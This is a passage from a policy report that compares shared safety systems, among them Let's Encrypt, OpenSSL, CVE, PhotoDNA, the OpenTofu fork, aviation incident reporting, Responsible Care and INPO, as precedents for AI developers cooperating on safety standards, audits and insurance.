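3. The site sends the certificate to each visitor's browser.
4. The browser checks the signature against a built-in list of trusted issuers. If the issuer isn't on the list, the visitor gets a warning.

Apple, Google, Mozilla and others each keep their own list of trusted issuers, as the magazine Increment explains, and sometimes remove an issuer for breaking the rules. C2PA's list works in much the same way.

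In 2015, the five largest commercial issuers charged an average of $178 a year for a basic certificate, and administrators often needed over an hour to install one. Browsers loaded more than half of all pages without encryption. *Let's Encrypt*, by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, describes how they built a free issuer. In 2012, a group at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, was working on automatic certificates, while a team at Mozilla was planning a free issuer. The two groups joined forces in 2013 and set up a non-profit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), partly because nobody can own a non-profit. Its issuer, Let's Encrypt, opened to the public in December 2015.

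Automation made the certificates cheap enough to give away. Let's Encrypt sends a random code to the software on the applicant's site, the software posts the code at an agreed address there, and Let's Encrypt checks for it. Only someone who controls the site could have posted it, so no employee has to look at the application. Let's Encrypt issued 538 million certificates in just over three years. ISRG spent about $3 million in 2018, and at that rate each certificate cost roughly two cents. AI safety audits would be harder to give away, because checking whether a model is safe is much less clear-cut than checking whether a code is on a website.

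Technology companies paid for most of the early work. In 2018, corporate sponsors still supplied 83% of ISRG's funding. In the first ten months of 2025, sponsorships made up 40% of its income, and most of the rest came from grants and contributions (ISRG, 2025), though the 2018 and 2025 categories may not match exactly. Three of ISRG's ten directors work for Cisco, Amazon and the hosting company OVHcloud, so these companies have a say but no majority.

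By 2025, Let's Encrypt was serving 762 million websites. Browsers now encrypt over 95% of page loads in many parts of the world, up from 39% when Let's Encrypt started, though ISRG says it can't claim all the credit. ISRG (2024) cites a count in which 59.1% of all websites used Let's Encrypt in November 2024. A mistake at an issuer that large affects many people, and in January 2022 a technical error forced Let's Encrypt to revoke about two million certificates.

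Websites can leave Let's Encrypt fairly easily, though, because its founders turned their way of requesting certificates into an open standard. A site can send the same kind of request to any other issuer that supports the standard. This limits what Let's Encrypt could do to its users, even though it serves such a large share of the web.

### The browser makers' power

Let's Encrypt depends on the companies that make browsers. A new issuer's certificates are nearly useless until browsers trust them, and an addition to their lists of trusted issuers can take years to reach most people's devices. ISRG first looked into buying an established issuer's trusted key, at an estimated $1 million to $8 million. It then persuaded IdenTrust, an existing issuer, to vouch for its certificates. All the major browsers and operating systems had accepted ISRG's own key by August 2018, almost three years after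 the launch.

Certificate issuers and browser makers agree on common rules in the CA/Browser Forum. According to Helme's *Ballot SC22*, a proposal needs the votes of two thirds of the issuers and more than half of the browser makers. In 2019, the Forum voted on cutting the maximum life of a certificate from about 27 months to about a year. Earlier expiry limits what a thief can do with a stolen key, but it makes more work for customers who renew by hand. The proposal failed, with 11 issuers in favour, 20 against and two abstaining (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC022v2*, 2019).

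Five months later, Apple announced the limit anyway. From September 2020, Safari would reject any new certificate that lasted more than 398 days. Entrust's *Apple Announces 398 Day Maximum Certificate Lifetime* (2020) warned that an issuer that ignored the limit might also lose Apple's trust altogether. Apple's public announcement didn't mention this second penalty, and Santoni (2020), in *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, asked Apple to put it in writing or explain why it wouldn't. iTnews' *September ushers in halved TLS cert lifespans* reports that the issuers that had opposed the change complied by May, and that Mozilla and Google adopted the same limit in July.

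In 2025, the Forum voted to shorten the maximum further in stages, to 47 days by 2029. Twenty-five issuers voted in favour, five abstained and none voted against, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). Six of those in favour, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, had voted against the much milder cut in 2019. Automation had made frequent renewal easier, which probably changed some minds, but the issuers also knew that Apple could impose a limit without their agreement.

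Browser makers can also remove a certificate issuer. In June 2024, Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, and it later set the date at 12 November in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024). Google's reason was that Entrust had failed for years to meet compliance standards and fix security problems, according to TechRadar's *Google Chrome is dropping support for a key privacy system*.

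In these cases the browser makers used their power to make the web safer, and a majority of issuers had voted against the first change. Still, one company overrode a formal vote without breaking the Forum's rules, because it owned the product that most directly determines whether a certificate is worth having. If a large cloud provider or app store chose which AI safety certificates to accept, it would similarly have a lot of power over auditors, regardless of its votes in the body that wrote the standard.

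### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free software library that many websites use to set up encrypted connections. In April 2014, researchers disclosed a flaw in it called Heartbleed, which let attackers read passwords and secret keys from a server's memory. Companies had to update their servers, replace their certificates and ask users to change their passwords.

Eleven developers, mostly volunteers, maintained OpenSSL at the time. Its foundation had one full-time developer, had received $2,000 in donations the year before, and had never taken in more than $1 million from consulting and support, according to MIT Technology Review's *Where’s the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking*. In the week after the Heartbleed disclosure, it received about $9,000 more, mostly from individuals. Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation, said it needed half a dozen full-time employees (ITPro's *OpenSSL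 founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*). If each employee cost $200,000 a year, 500 large companies could have paid for all of them with $2,400 a year each. Replacing certificates and resetting passwords surely cost many of those companies more than that, but none had a reason to volunteer the money.

After the Heartbleed bug, nineteen companies committed almost $4 million to a new fund for important open-source projects, according to OpenForum Europe's *More than a year after Heartbleed, has anything changed*. The funders and the Linux Foundation chose the projects, with help from outside experts (Linux Foundation's *Announcing Rapid Progress on Core Infrastructure Initiative*). For OpenSSL, the fund paid for a security audit and for two people to work full time for three years. It also made possible the team's first meeting in 15 years (Linux Foundation's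 *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere*).

The money did not last, and OpenSSL (2023) wrote that the developers had always expected it to be a short-term measure. It added that contracts to build particular features hadn't brought in reliable income either. Sponsorship varied from year to year. The project is active today. The OpenSSL Corporation has business and technical committees that help set its priorities, and it planned a major new version for 2026.

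No company took control of OpenSSL, and anyone could have copied it. Companies that can afford to maintain their own version may do so, as Google does with BoringSSL. ISRG pays for a replacement called Rustls, which it says is faster than both. These alternatives make it less likely that one flaw will affect everyone, but a company with its own version also has less reason to help pay for OpenSSL.

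### The CVE catalogue

CVE is a catalogue that gives every publicly known software flaw its own number, so that security teams, software makers and officials know they mean the same one. Heartbleed, for example, is CVE-2014-0160. The non-profit MITRE has managed the catalogue since 1999 under a contract with the US government, according to Government Technology's *Cyber Program Gets Federal Funding Extension, New Home*.

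In April 2025, MITRE disclosed that the contract was about to expire with no renewal in place. Some members of CVE's board announced that they would form an independent CVE Foundation to take over the programme, because they had long worried about relying on one government for funding. A few hours later, CISA, the American cybersecurity agency that pays for CVE, extended the contract (Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025)). The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* put the contract's value at $57.8 million and the extension at 11 months, and said CISA did not answer questions about what would happen afterwards.

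The next deadline passed more quietly. Officials told CVE's board in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March" and that plans went well beyond that month, according to minutes reported by the security magazine CSO. CISA told the magazine that the programme was fully funded under its "leadership and sponsorship". Government Technology had expected CVE to move to the new foundation eventually, but the agency was still in charge. Energy Central's *The good news is CISA will probably keep paying for the CVE* makes the unconfirmed claims that the foundation had already found more than enough money and that CISA pressured people to keep the programme where it was. If so, a government agency may be as reluctant as a company to give up a shared system, even when somebody else offers to pay.

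Leaving CVE is harder than leaving OpenSSL. Anyone can copy the existing entries, but a second catalogue with different numbers would bring back the confusion that CVE was meant to end. CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* reported that rival organisations were forming at the time of the scare. Users are unlikely to switch to one until they expect most other users to switch too, as in the benchmark example.

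### PhotoDNA and its lists

Microsoft has always owned PhotoDNA, a program that finds known images of child sexual abuse. It started developing the program with Dartmouth College in 2009. Microsoft explains that the same images kept circulating online, and that people could hide them from an exact comparison by resizing them or adding a small mark. PhotoDNA computes a signature from a picture's main features, so a slightly altered copy still matches. C2PA, by contrast, needs a signature that changes after any edit.

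A platform that uses PhotoDNA computes a signature for each uploaded picture and checks it against a list of signatures of illegal images. Whoever keeps the list decides what the platform can find, and Microsoft leaves this to other organisations. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) keeps a list based on the worst images that online services have reported to it (Digital Trends' *Microsoft is automating the fight against child pornography*). NCMEC also runs a system that lets companies share signatures with each other (Thorn's *Microsoft Expands PhotoDNA to Fight Child Abuse Imagery*). The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had a separate list of 300,000 signatures by 2018 (Microsoft's *How PhotoDNA for Video is being used to fight online child exploitation* (2018)).

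Microsoft controls who may use the software and for what. It first gave organisations a version to run on their own computers, and now also offers an online service, free to those that its outside vetting service approves. For years the licence covered only child abuse images. Microsoft later extended it to terrorist content and to intimate images of adults shared without their consent, according to the Tech Coalition, an industry group that fights online child abuse. As with child abuse images, organisations other than Microsoft keep the lists of this material.

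Neither Microsoft nor the people who keep the signature lists can do much with PhotoDNA alone. Microsoft could not turn it into a general censorship tool without the list keepers' help, and the list keepers could not use it against terrorist videos until Microsoft allowed it. The platforms have less power than either, because they have to trust the signatures without being able to see the images they were made from.

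Switching from PhotoDNA to another program would take a lot of work. Nobody can turn a PhotoDNA signature back into a picture, so there is no way to convert the lists to a different format. An organisation with legal access to the original images would have to compute every signature again. If Microsoft closed the service, as Google is doing with Perspective, this work would fall mainly on NCMEC and the other organisations that keep lists.

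Microsoft and the Tech Coalition both credit PhotoDNA with detecting millions of illegal images, though neither is a neutral judge. For about 17 years, Microsoft has had the power to cut off PhotoDNA's users, and there is no sign that it has misused that power. This is probably largely because it gains little when other platforms fail to find these images.

### Terraform and the OpenTofu fork

Engineers use Terraform to set up servers and networks from written instructions. Its maker, HashiCorp, let anyone copy and modify the code until 10 August 2023, when it announced a stricter licence for all future releases. The new licence barred companies from using those releases in services that competed with HashiCorp's own. HashiCorp (2023) said the change would give it more control over how others made money from its products. Edge (2023), in *HashiCorp, Terraform, and OpenTF*, pointed out that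 several other projects had suddenly stopped being open source in earlier years.

More than 100 companies and 400 individuals pledged time and resources to keep Terraform open, according to OpenTofu, the project that grew out of the protest. They asked HashiCorp to reverse the licence change, had no reply by 25 August, and forked the last version under the old licence. The Linux Foundation (2023) agreed to host the fork in September, so that no single company would own it. OpenTofu's first release, in January 2024, gave users a free alternative about five months after the change. It worked as a direct replacement for Terraform, according to Voss, in *The Terms You Did Not Sign*.

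It's unclear how many of them moved. HashiCorp sent the project a cease-and-desist notice in April 2024, according to Wikipedia's *OpenTofu*, but the fork continued under the old licence. That same month, IBM announced that it would buy HashiCorp for $6.4 billion. The fork evidently had not destroyed the company's value, and both sides seem to have got much of what they wanted.

The fork had unusually good support because its five founding sponsors sold services built around Terraform. The new licence threatened their business, which gave them a strong reason to pay developers. Safety tools may not have users with such a strong financial reason to support them. The library of tests for Inspect, for example, struggled to pay its maintainers.

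### Android

Google also publishes the code for Android, its operating system for phones, but phone makers have found Android much harder to leave than Terraform. Most of them need Google's apps, particularly its app store, because customers expect them, and these apps are not part of the open code. To get the apps, phone makers had to install Google Search and the Chrome browser and sign "anti-fragmentation agreements", promising not to sell devices with versions of Android that Google hadn't approved.

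Suppose a company sells 20 million phones a year with Google's apps and wants to try a fork on 100,000 more. The agreement would require it to first give up Google's apps on all 20 million, when otherwise it would risk only the money it spent on the experiment. Running two systems side by side is one of the main ways to keep a market from tipping toward a single system, and the agreements ruled it out. Promptfoo's hosted tests create a similar but much weaker dependence, since OpenAI doesn't stop anyone from using a fork as well.

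The European Commission opened an investigation in April 2015 and decided in 2018 that Google had abused its dominant position. A lower court struck down the part of the decision about some revenue-sharing deals and set the fine at €4.125 billion. On 2 July 2026, the EU's highest court dismissed Google's last appeal (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Google Android*, 2026). The ruling covers both the required apps and the ban on forks (Batchelor, Terra and Leshev, *Google Android, the Final Chapter*, 2026).

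The court also rejected Google's justifications for the agreements. It did not require the Commission to work out what would have happened without them (Willkie, 2026). So the ruling confirms that the agreements strengthened Google's position, but it does not establish that any fork would have succeeded. A fork would still have needed an app store that customers liked. The case took more than eleven years, too long to help a phone maker that wanted to try a fork in 2015.

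### Rambus and the memory-chip standards

JEDEC, a trade organisation that sets standards for computer memory, adopted a standard called SDRAM in 1993 and an improved version, DDR SDRAM, in 1998. According to Quimbee's *Rambus Inc. v. FTC*, the second standard used four inventions belonging to Rambus, a company that licenses memory technology. Once chip makers had built their products around the standard, they could not easily avoid Rambus's patents. This gave Rambus the same kind of power as the patent owner in the earlier example.

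The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, concluded in 2006 that Rambus had deceived JEDEC by hiding its patent interests and had gained an illegal monopoly. Its order limited the royalties Rambus could charge. But an appeals court in Washington set the order aside on 22 April 2008, as May (2008) reported in *FTC Determination that Rambus Abused Standard-Setting Process Vacated*.

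The court asked what JEDEC would have done if Rambus had been open about its patents. JEDEC might have chosen other technology, in which case the deception kept competitors out of the standard and could be illegal. Or it might have chosen the same technology but made Rambus promise fair prices first. If Rambus then charged 3% where it would have promised 1%, chip makers paid more, but no rival lost a place in the standard. The court held that deception by a lawful monopolist to get high prices "normally has no particular tendency to exclude rivals" (quoted in Mondaq's *Rambus Decision*). The FTC lost because it had not ruled out this second possibility.

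The court sent the case back to the FTC, according to Troutman's *Antitrust*. The full court denied the FTC's request for a rehearing, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2009.

A standards body can still win a case like this if it proves that it would have chosen a different method. But that is hard to prove years later, so developers who write a common safety standard would be unwise to count on competition law to undo a mistake. They would be safer getting promises about patents and prices before they commit to a method.

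### How the cases compare

| System | Who pays | Who decides | How easily can users leave? | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt | Sponsors, grants and donors | A non-profit, under browser makers' rules | Easily, to another issuer | Free certificates for 762 million websites |
| Lists of trusted issuers | Browser makers | Browser makers | Issuers have nowhere else to go | Stricter security, imposed after issuers had voted against it |
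| OpenSSL | Sponsors, customers and volunteers | Its developers, with advisory committees | Easily, for those with enough engineers | Recovered from Heartbleed, but without steady income for years |
| CVE | US government | CISA, MITRE and a board | With difficulty, because everyone uses the same numbers | Funded again, still under CISA |
| PhotoDNA | Microsoft; others pay for the lists | Microsoft for the software, others for the lists | With difficulty, because the lists need new signatures | Widely used, no known abuse |
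| Terraform | HashiCorp | HashiCorp | Fairly easily, to OpenTofu | Stricter licence and a working fork |
| Android | Google | Google | With difficulty, because phones need Google's apps | Final ruling against Google after eleven years |
| JEDEC memory standards | Member companies | Members, but Rambus held key patents | With great difficulty, once products were on sale | FTC's order against Rambus overturned |

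Having several funders seems to help, but it isn't enough. CVE nearly stopped because one government contract was about to run out, and ISRG is less exposed to that risk because it has many funders. But OpenSSL also had many possible funders, and few gave anything before Heartbleed. ISRG has an executive director and staff whose job includes raising money, while OpenSSL's volunteers already had a demanding job.

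Company ownership caused the most trouble when the owner competed with the system's users. HashiCorp changed its licence to restrict competitors, and Google's agreements held back rival versions of Android. Microsoft has had no similar reason to restrict PhotoDNA. So there is more reason to worry about a safety tool whose owner sells AI models, as OpenAI does, than about one whose owner only wants people to use it. Non-profit ownership prevents a sale, but Let's Encrypt, which a non-profit runs, still depends on the browser makers.

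Being able to switch to a replacement protected users much faster than going to court did. Terraform's users had a replacement in about five months, while the Android case took eleven years and the Rambus case ended with no limit on royalties. But switching worked that well only because Terraform was useful on its own, unlike a safety benchmark or a certificate, and because several companies had money at stake.

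These cases can't show how common each outcome is, because they are a selected sample of famous systems. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 shared systems have a crisis, and journalists write about all 10 but only one in a hundred of the others. About half of the systems people read about will then have had a crisis, although only 1% of all systems did. Successes are selected too. Aas and colleagues note that other proposals for protecting the whole web failed where Let's Encrypt succeeded, and far fewer people remember those. A fair estimate would need a list of shared systems drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out.

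## What happened when rival firms shared safety in other industries?

Users of shared software can often copy it and leave. In older industries, companies that share safety usually have to rely on what competitors do inside their own factories, aircraft and reactors, which outsiders can't easily inspect. How well this worked depended more on what happened to companies that ignored the shared system than on who owned it.

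### Volvo's seat belt

In 1959, Volvo began selling cars with a three-point seat belt designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin. Bohlin explained in his 1962 American patent, *Safety belt*, that older belts with a chest strap and a hip strap put much of the load on the seat's backrest, which could bend forward or break loose. His belt was one continuous loop across the chest and hips, anchored to the car itself at three points, one behind the shoulder and one on the floor at each side of the seat.

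The patent covered only this arrangement. It cites an earlier American belt that also combined lap and shoulder straps. The Swedish Intellectual Property Office was unsure whether Bohlin's belt was new enough to patent, according to its *Life-saving invention*. A rival that didn't want to deal with Volvo could have used a different design, though probably a worse one.

Volvo also built on publicly funded work. In the 1950s, Vattenfall, Sweden's state power company, wanted to protect employees who drove for work. It asked car makers for belts, but they worried that belts would make driving look dangerous. Two Vattenfall engineers then developed a diagonal belt, using crash tests and cars dropped from a crane. *The Seat Belt* (Andreasson and Baeckstroem, 2000) reports that Vattenfall ended the project in 1959 and left the industry to continue it. Volvo's owners have sometimes acknowledged that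 the company drew on others' earlier work. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* says that someone presented a prototype to Volvo and that Bohlin perfected it.

Volvo is often said to have given away its seat-belt patent to save lives. Volvo Cars wrote in 2009 that it had made the patent available to all car makers "immediately", while Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* dates the decision to about 1963. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction accepts the story, but its sources all date from 2009 or later, and it traces a much-repeated quotation about a "free life-saving tool" to a 2013 article. Volvo probably did give the patent away in some form, since nobody seems to have produced a royalty bill. It is less clear whether Volvo granted a free licence, which would have given rivals a firm right to use the belt, or only decided not to sue, which might have left it free to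 change its mind.

American patents then lasted 17 years from the date of grant, so Volvo could have tried to collect royalties on its three-point seat belt until July 1979. Belts became compulsory equipment in 1968, and at 10 million new cars a year, even $1 a car would have come to more than $100 million between then and the patent's expiry. Rivals could have avoided some of these royalties by using other designs. AAA Northeast, a motorists' club, notes that the 1968 rule didn't specify a design and that many makers fitted separate lap and shoulder belts, even though the three-point belt was nearly a decade old.

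Getting people to wear belts took much longer than giving away the design. American drivers showed no interest in optional belts in the 1950s, according to a Volvo (1999) press release. Eleven years after the equipment rule, only about 11% of them wore one, according to the National Academies. The Australian state of Victoria made wearing belts compulsory in 1970, and the other states soon followed. By 1977, 90% of people wore them (*Reduction in road fatalities and injuries after legislation* (1979)). *The effects of seat belt legislation on road traffic injuries* (1977) credits Victoria's law with cutting deaths and injuries among car occupants in crashes by about a third. West Germany made wearing belts compulsory in 1976 but did not fine people for going without one until 1984. The fine raised the wearing rate from about 60% to over 90%, according to *The life-saver that was only slowly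 accepted*, a history by the German patent office (DPMA).

Bohlin's seat belt is a good precedent for publishing safety methods because it needed no central operator, so Volvo had little continuing control over companies that copied it. But it gives little reason to expect companies or customers to use what others publish. More than three quarters of new cars in Sweden had belts by 1961, but in most other countries the design, though free, wasn't widely used until laws required it years later.

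### What airlines tell each other

In September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, compared his company's safety work with Google and Anthropic to aviation, where competitors have cooperated for decades (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Aviation is probably the most attractive precedent, since airlines compete hard on price but still share information about what goes wrong.

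Rival firms didn't always share safety information. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes to NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, pays for the system but doesn't run it, because people were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it releases a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of it some other way. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

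Airlines began pooling larger amounts of data in 2007, in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. It combines employees' reports with recordings from aircraft, which can show that many planes approach a particular runway too fast. MITRE, the non-profit that manages the CVE catalogue, holds the data. An airline can compare itself with the whole industry but can't look up a named rival. A board of FAA and industry representatives decides what to study, and the FAA has agreed not to use the pooled data to punish anyone. Federal law also lets the FAA refuse public records requests for safety information that airlines volunteer.

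The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint government and industry group that uses such data, says the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Data sharing doesn't explain the whole fall. Aircraft also improved in those years, and the FAA made airlines install equipment that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. There is no similar group of airlines that didn't share data, so nobody can tell how much of the fall came from sharing.

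Collecting data also doesn't mean that anyone will act on it. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found existing records of more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and commercial planes near the airport since October 2021. The FAA had access to these records and could have moved the helicopter route.

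Lehane's comparison is right about the common interest. A crash frightens passengers away from every airline, and a serious AI accident could bring strict rules for every developer. Other parts of the comparison are weaker:

- Protection from punishment is valuable to a pilot because the FAA can suspend a pilot's licence. An AI developer that faces few penalties has little to gain from a promise of leniency.
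- An anonymous report from one of dozens of airlines is hard to trace. If only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic share reports, each reader can rule out its own company and is left with two candidates.
- A report of a misread chart tells a rival airline nothing about how to win customers. A report on an AI failure may reveal what an unreleased model can do or how its developer trained it.

The first two problems seem fixable. A law could require developers to report serious incidents and reduce penalties for prompt reports, and more companies could join. The third is harder to fix, but a neutral body could remove commercial details, as NASA removes names. Such a body might also have warned other developers sooner about the OpenAI agent in the Australian health website.

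### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and Americans' opinion of the whole chemical industry got worse. The share with a favourable view fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In response, the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989. Its roughly 180 members, which made most of the industry's output, had to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices.

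The codes listed what companies should do but set no targets for the results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could choose by how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that it could meet this requirement by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and the association had never expelled one for falling short. A board member described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

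Companies can free ride on this arrangement in two ways. A company can stay outside and benefit from the industry's improved reputation without contributing. Or it can join and only pretend to do the work, which economists call moral hazard. The arrangement is also prone to adverse selection, because the companies with the most to hide have the most reason to join.

Suppose the reputational benefit of membership is worth 4 to a company. Following the code costs a careful company 1, because it already does most of what the code requires. A careless company would have to spend 6 to follow the code, but only 0.5 to fill in the forms. If nobody checks, the careful company gains 3 by joining and the careless one gains 3.5 by joining and only filling in the forms, so both join and outsiders can't tell them apart. Now suppose inspectors catch half of the companies that only fill in the forms, and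 each company caught loses 10. The careless company would then expect to lose 1.5 by pretending and 2 by following the code, so it stays out, and outsiders can infer that a member is careful.

King and Lenox tested this with the government's Toxic Release Inventory, in which plants report the toxic chemicals they release. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was and compared plants with others of similar size in the same industry. Among about 1,500 companies, members improved significantly more slowly than non-members, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The whole industry was getting cleaner, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency.

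Members of Responsible Care could have cut pollution more slowly for reasons unrelated to the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, accounted for this by using factors that influenced whether a company took part but shouldn't have directly affected a plant's later pollution, such as whether the company belonged to the trade association before the programme began. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the gap equalled nearly four years of typical reductions.

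Accidents, by contrast, seem to have fallen. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that Responsible Care cut serious accidents at members' plants by 69%, from 4.3 to 1.3 per 100 plants a year. This result is shakier because members had more accidents than non-members, and the estimated benefit appears only after a statistical correction for the kinds of plants that joined. The estimate was also significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than usual, and the study found no clear effect on fatal accidents.

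Still, the researchers have a sensible explanation for the difference. An accident injures a company's own workers and raises its insurance costs, and managers can prevent some accidents just by being more careful. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and much of the benefit goes to the neighbours. If Responsible Care is a guide, a voluntary code for AI developers would help with everyday reliability but do little to prevent catastrophes that mostly hurt outsiders.

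The trade association replaced the old codes and made outside certification mandatory from 2005. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* says, citing a federal report, that King and Lenox's research directly helped improve the programme. Neither pollution estimate covers the certified version, so the bad results aren't evidence against it. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a broader debate about voluntary programmes, in which some researchers think they work quite well and others think they do nothing or make things worse.

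### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

Nuclear operators built a stricter system. In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American power companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

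INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who watch operators at work and look for bad habits as well as broken rules. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The public never sees the ratings, but other chief executives do. Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the executives each company's results by name. Those at the top received congratulations, and those at the bottom had to explain themselves in front of their peers.

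Embarrassment alone didn't always work. According to Rees, INPO spent years pressing Philadelphia Electric to improve its Peach Bottom plant, with little success. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticised the company's management, and the company's chairman and president soon left. King and Lenox add that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that one of these assessments led to a shutdown. INPO rarely needs to do this because every operator knows it can go to the NRC.

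Reactor owners also face financial pressure. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the power companies it covers, requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when setting premiums. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if damages from an accident exceed the plant's own insurance, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute. The maximum is more than $150 million per reactor, so a well-run company could have to pay a large bill for another company's carelessness.

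Emergency shutdowns, a common measure of how smoothly plants run, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one a year by the late 1990s. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident and operators gained experience, so INPO's share of the improvement is uncertain. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, damage that INPO and the NRC had missed for years.

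Secrecy makes INPO harder to judge from outside. Its defenders say operators speak more openly to inspectors who won't publish what they hear. In 1992, a federal appeals court similarly reasoned that companies might stop volunteering information if the NRC could not keep it private, and let the agency withhold INPO's reports from a public-interest group. But people who live near a plant can't find out whether its rating is 1 or 4. If an AI standards body copied INPO, customers and smaller developers couldn't see its ratings either.

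### Underwriters Laboratories

In 1893, insurers worried that the electric lighting at the Chicago World's Fair could cause fires, and an engineer named William Merrill came to inspect it. The next year, he used insurers' money to open a testing laboratory in Chicago, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Insurers had good reason to fund the tests because they paid for fire damage, and they could all use the results of a single test.

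Manufacturers later took over the cost. They pay UL to test a product and then to make unannounced visits to the factory, and in return they may put UL's mark on what they sell. A laboratory might go easy on the companies that pay it, and those companies might also deceive the laboratory. In 1980, Federal Pacific Electric's parent company disclosed that Federal Pacific had used deceptive practices to obtain UL approval for circuit breakers, which were by then in a great many American homes.

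No general federal law requires UL's mark, but a manufacturer without any recognised mark has trouble selling. Large shops may refuse the product, building inspectors may reject it, and federal workplace rules require approved laboratories to test many kinds of electrical equipment. This gave UL great power while it was one of the few laboratories whose marks were widely accepted. In 1988, the government set up a system for recognising competitors, which can now test products against standards that UL wrote. A manufacturer that dislikes UL's prices can use another laboratory to show that it meets the same standard.

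UL Standards & Engagement, the non-profit that writes UL's standards, sold shares in UL's commercial testing company, UL Solutions, when the company listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024. The non-profit raised about $950 million and kept nearly all of the voting power. The money can support work on standards for a long time, and outside shareholders can't easily take control. But the non-profit also gains when UL Solutions sells more tests, so it has some reason to favour standards that require more testing. Competition from other laboratories makes this less worrying. An AI standards body that also owned the only approved auditor would have the same conflict without competition to limit it.

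### Which of these pressures do AI developers face?

| Industry | What companies shared | What made them comply | Does it exist for AI developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | A free design | Laws on fitting and wearing belts, backed by fines | Only in part; few laws require particular safeguards |
| Airlines | Reports of mistakes | A strong regulator that promised leniency | Hardly at all in the United States |
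| Chemicals, before 2005 | A code of conduct | Mild pressure from other members | Yes |
| Nuclear power | Inspections and ratings | Peers, an insurer, shared liability and a regulator that could close plants | Peer pressure only |
| Electrical goods | Tests and standards | Shops, insurers and inspectors that turned away unmarked products | Possible, if large customers ask for the same audit |

King thinks effective programmes need outside groups or a threat of regulation to discipline members, along with impartial checks, often by third parties. The cases in the table support him, since every system that clearly changed behaviour had someone outside the group of rivals who could penalise a company for ignoring it.

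Frontier AI developers do have an advantage over the chemical companies, because there are few enough of them for their chief executives to watch each other closely, as nuclear executives do. But in the 1980s, most American nuclear operators were local monopolies with regulated prices, so a company that helped a distant plant run better lost no customers to it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for the same customers and researchers, so they have more reason to hide problems from each other and more to gain from a rival's embarrassment.

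Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance could make frontier developers more careful, especially about catastrophes. A developer can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason of its own to prevent accidents that would do more damage than that. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and halves the yearly chance of a $50 billion accident, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. It prevents an average of $25 million in harm a year, so it is worth buying. But a developer with only $10 billion to lose would save an average of just $5 million a year, so it won't buy the safeguard. An insurer responsible for the full $50 billion could cut the yearly premium by up to $25 million if the developer used the safeguard, which would be enough to cover its cost.

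But the same developer has no reason to buy $50 billion of cover when its own losses stop at $10 billion. So Trout wants a law requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophes. Ideally they would share one specialised mutual, as nuclear operators do, and a developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the idea. Trout also acknowledges that insurers in other industries have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged them to comply superficially and hide information. A sole insurer would have a lot of power over what counts as safe, so the rules about who controls it would matter as much as the premiums.

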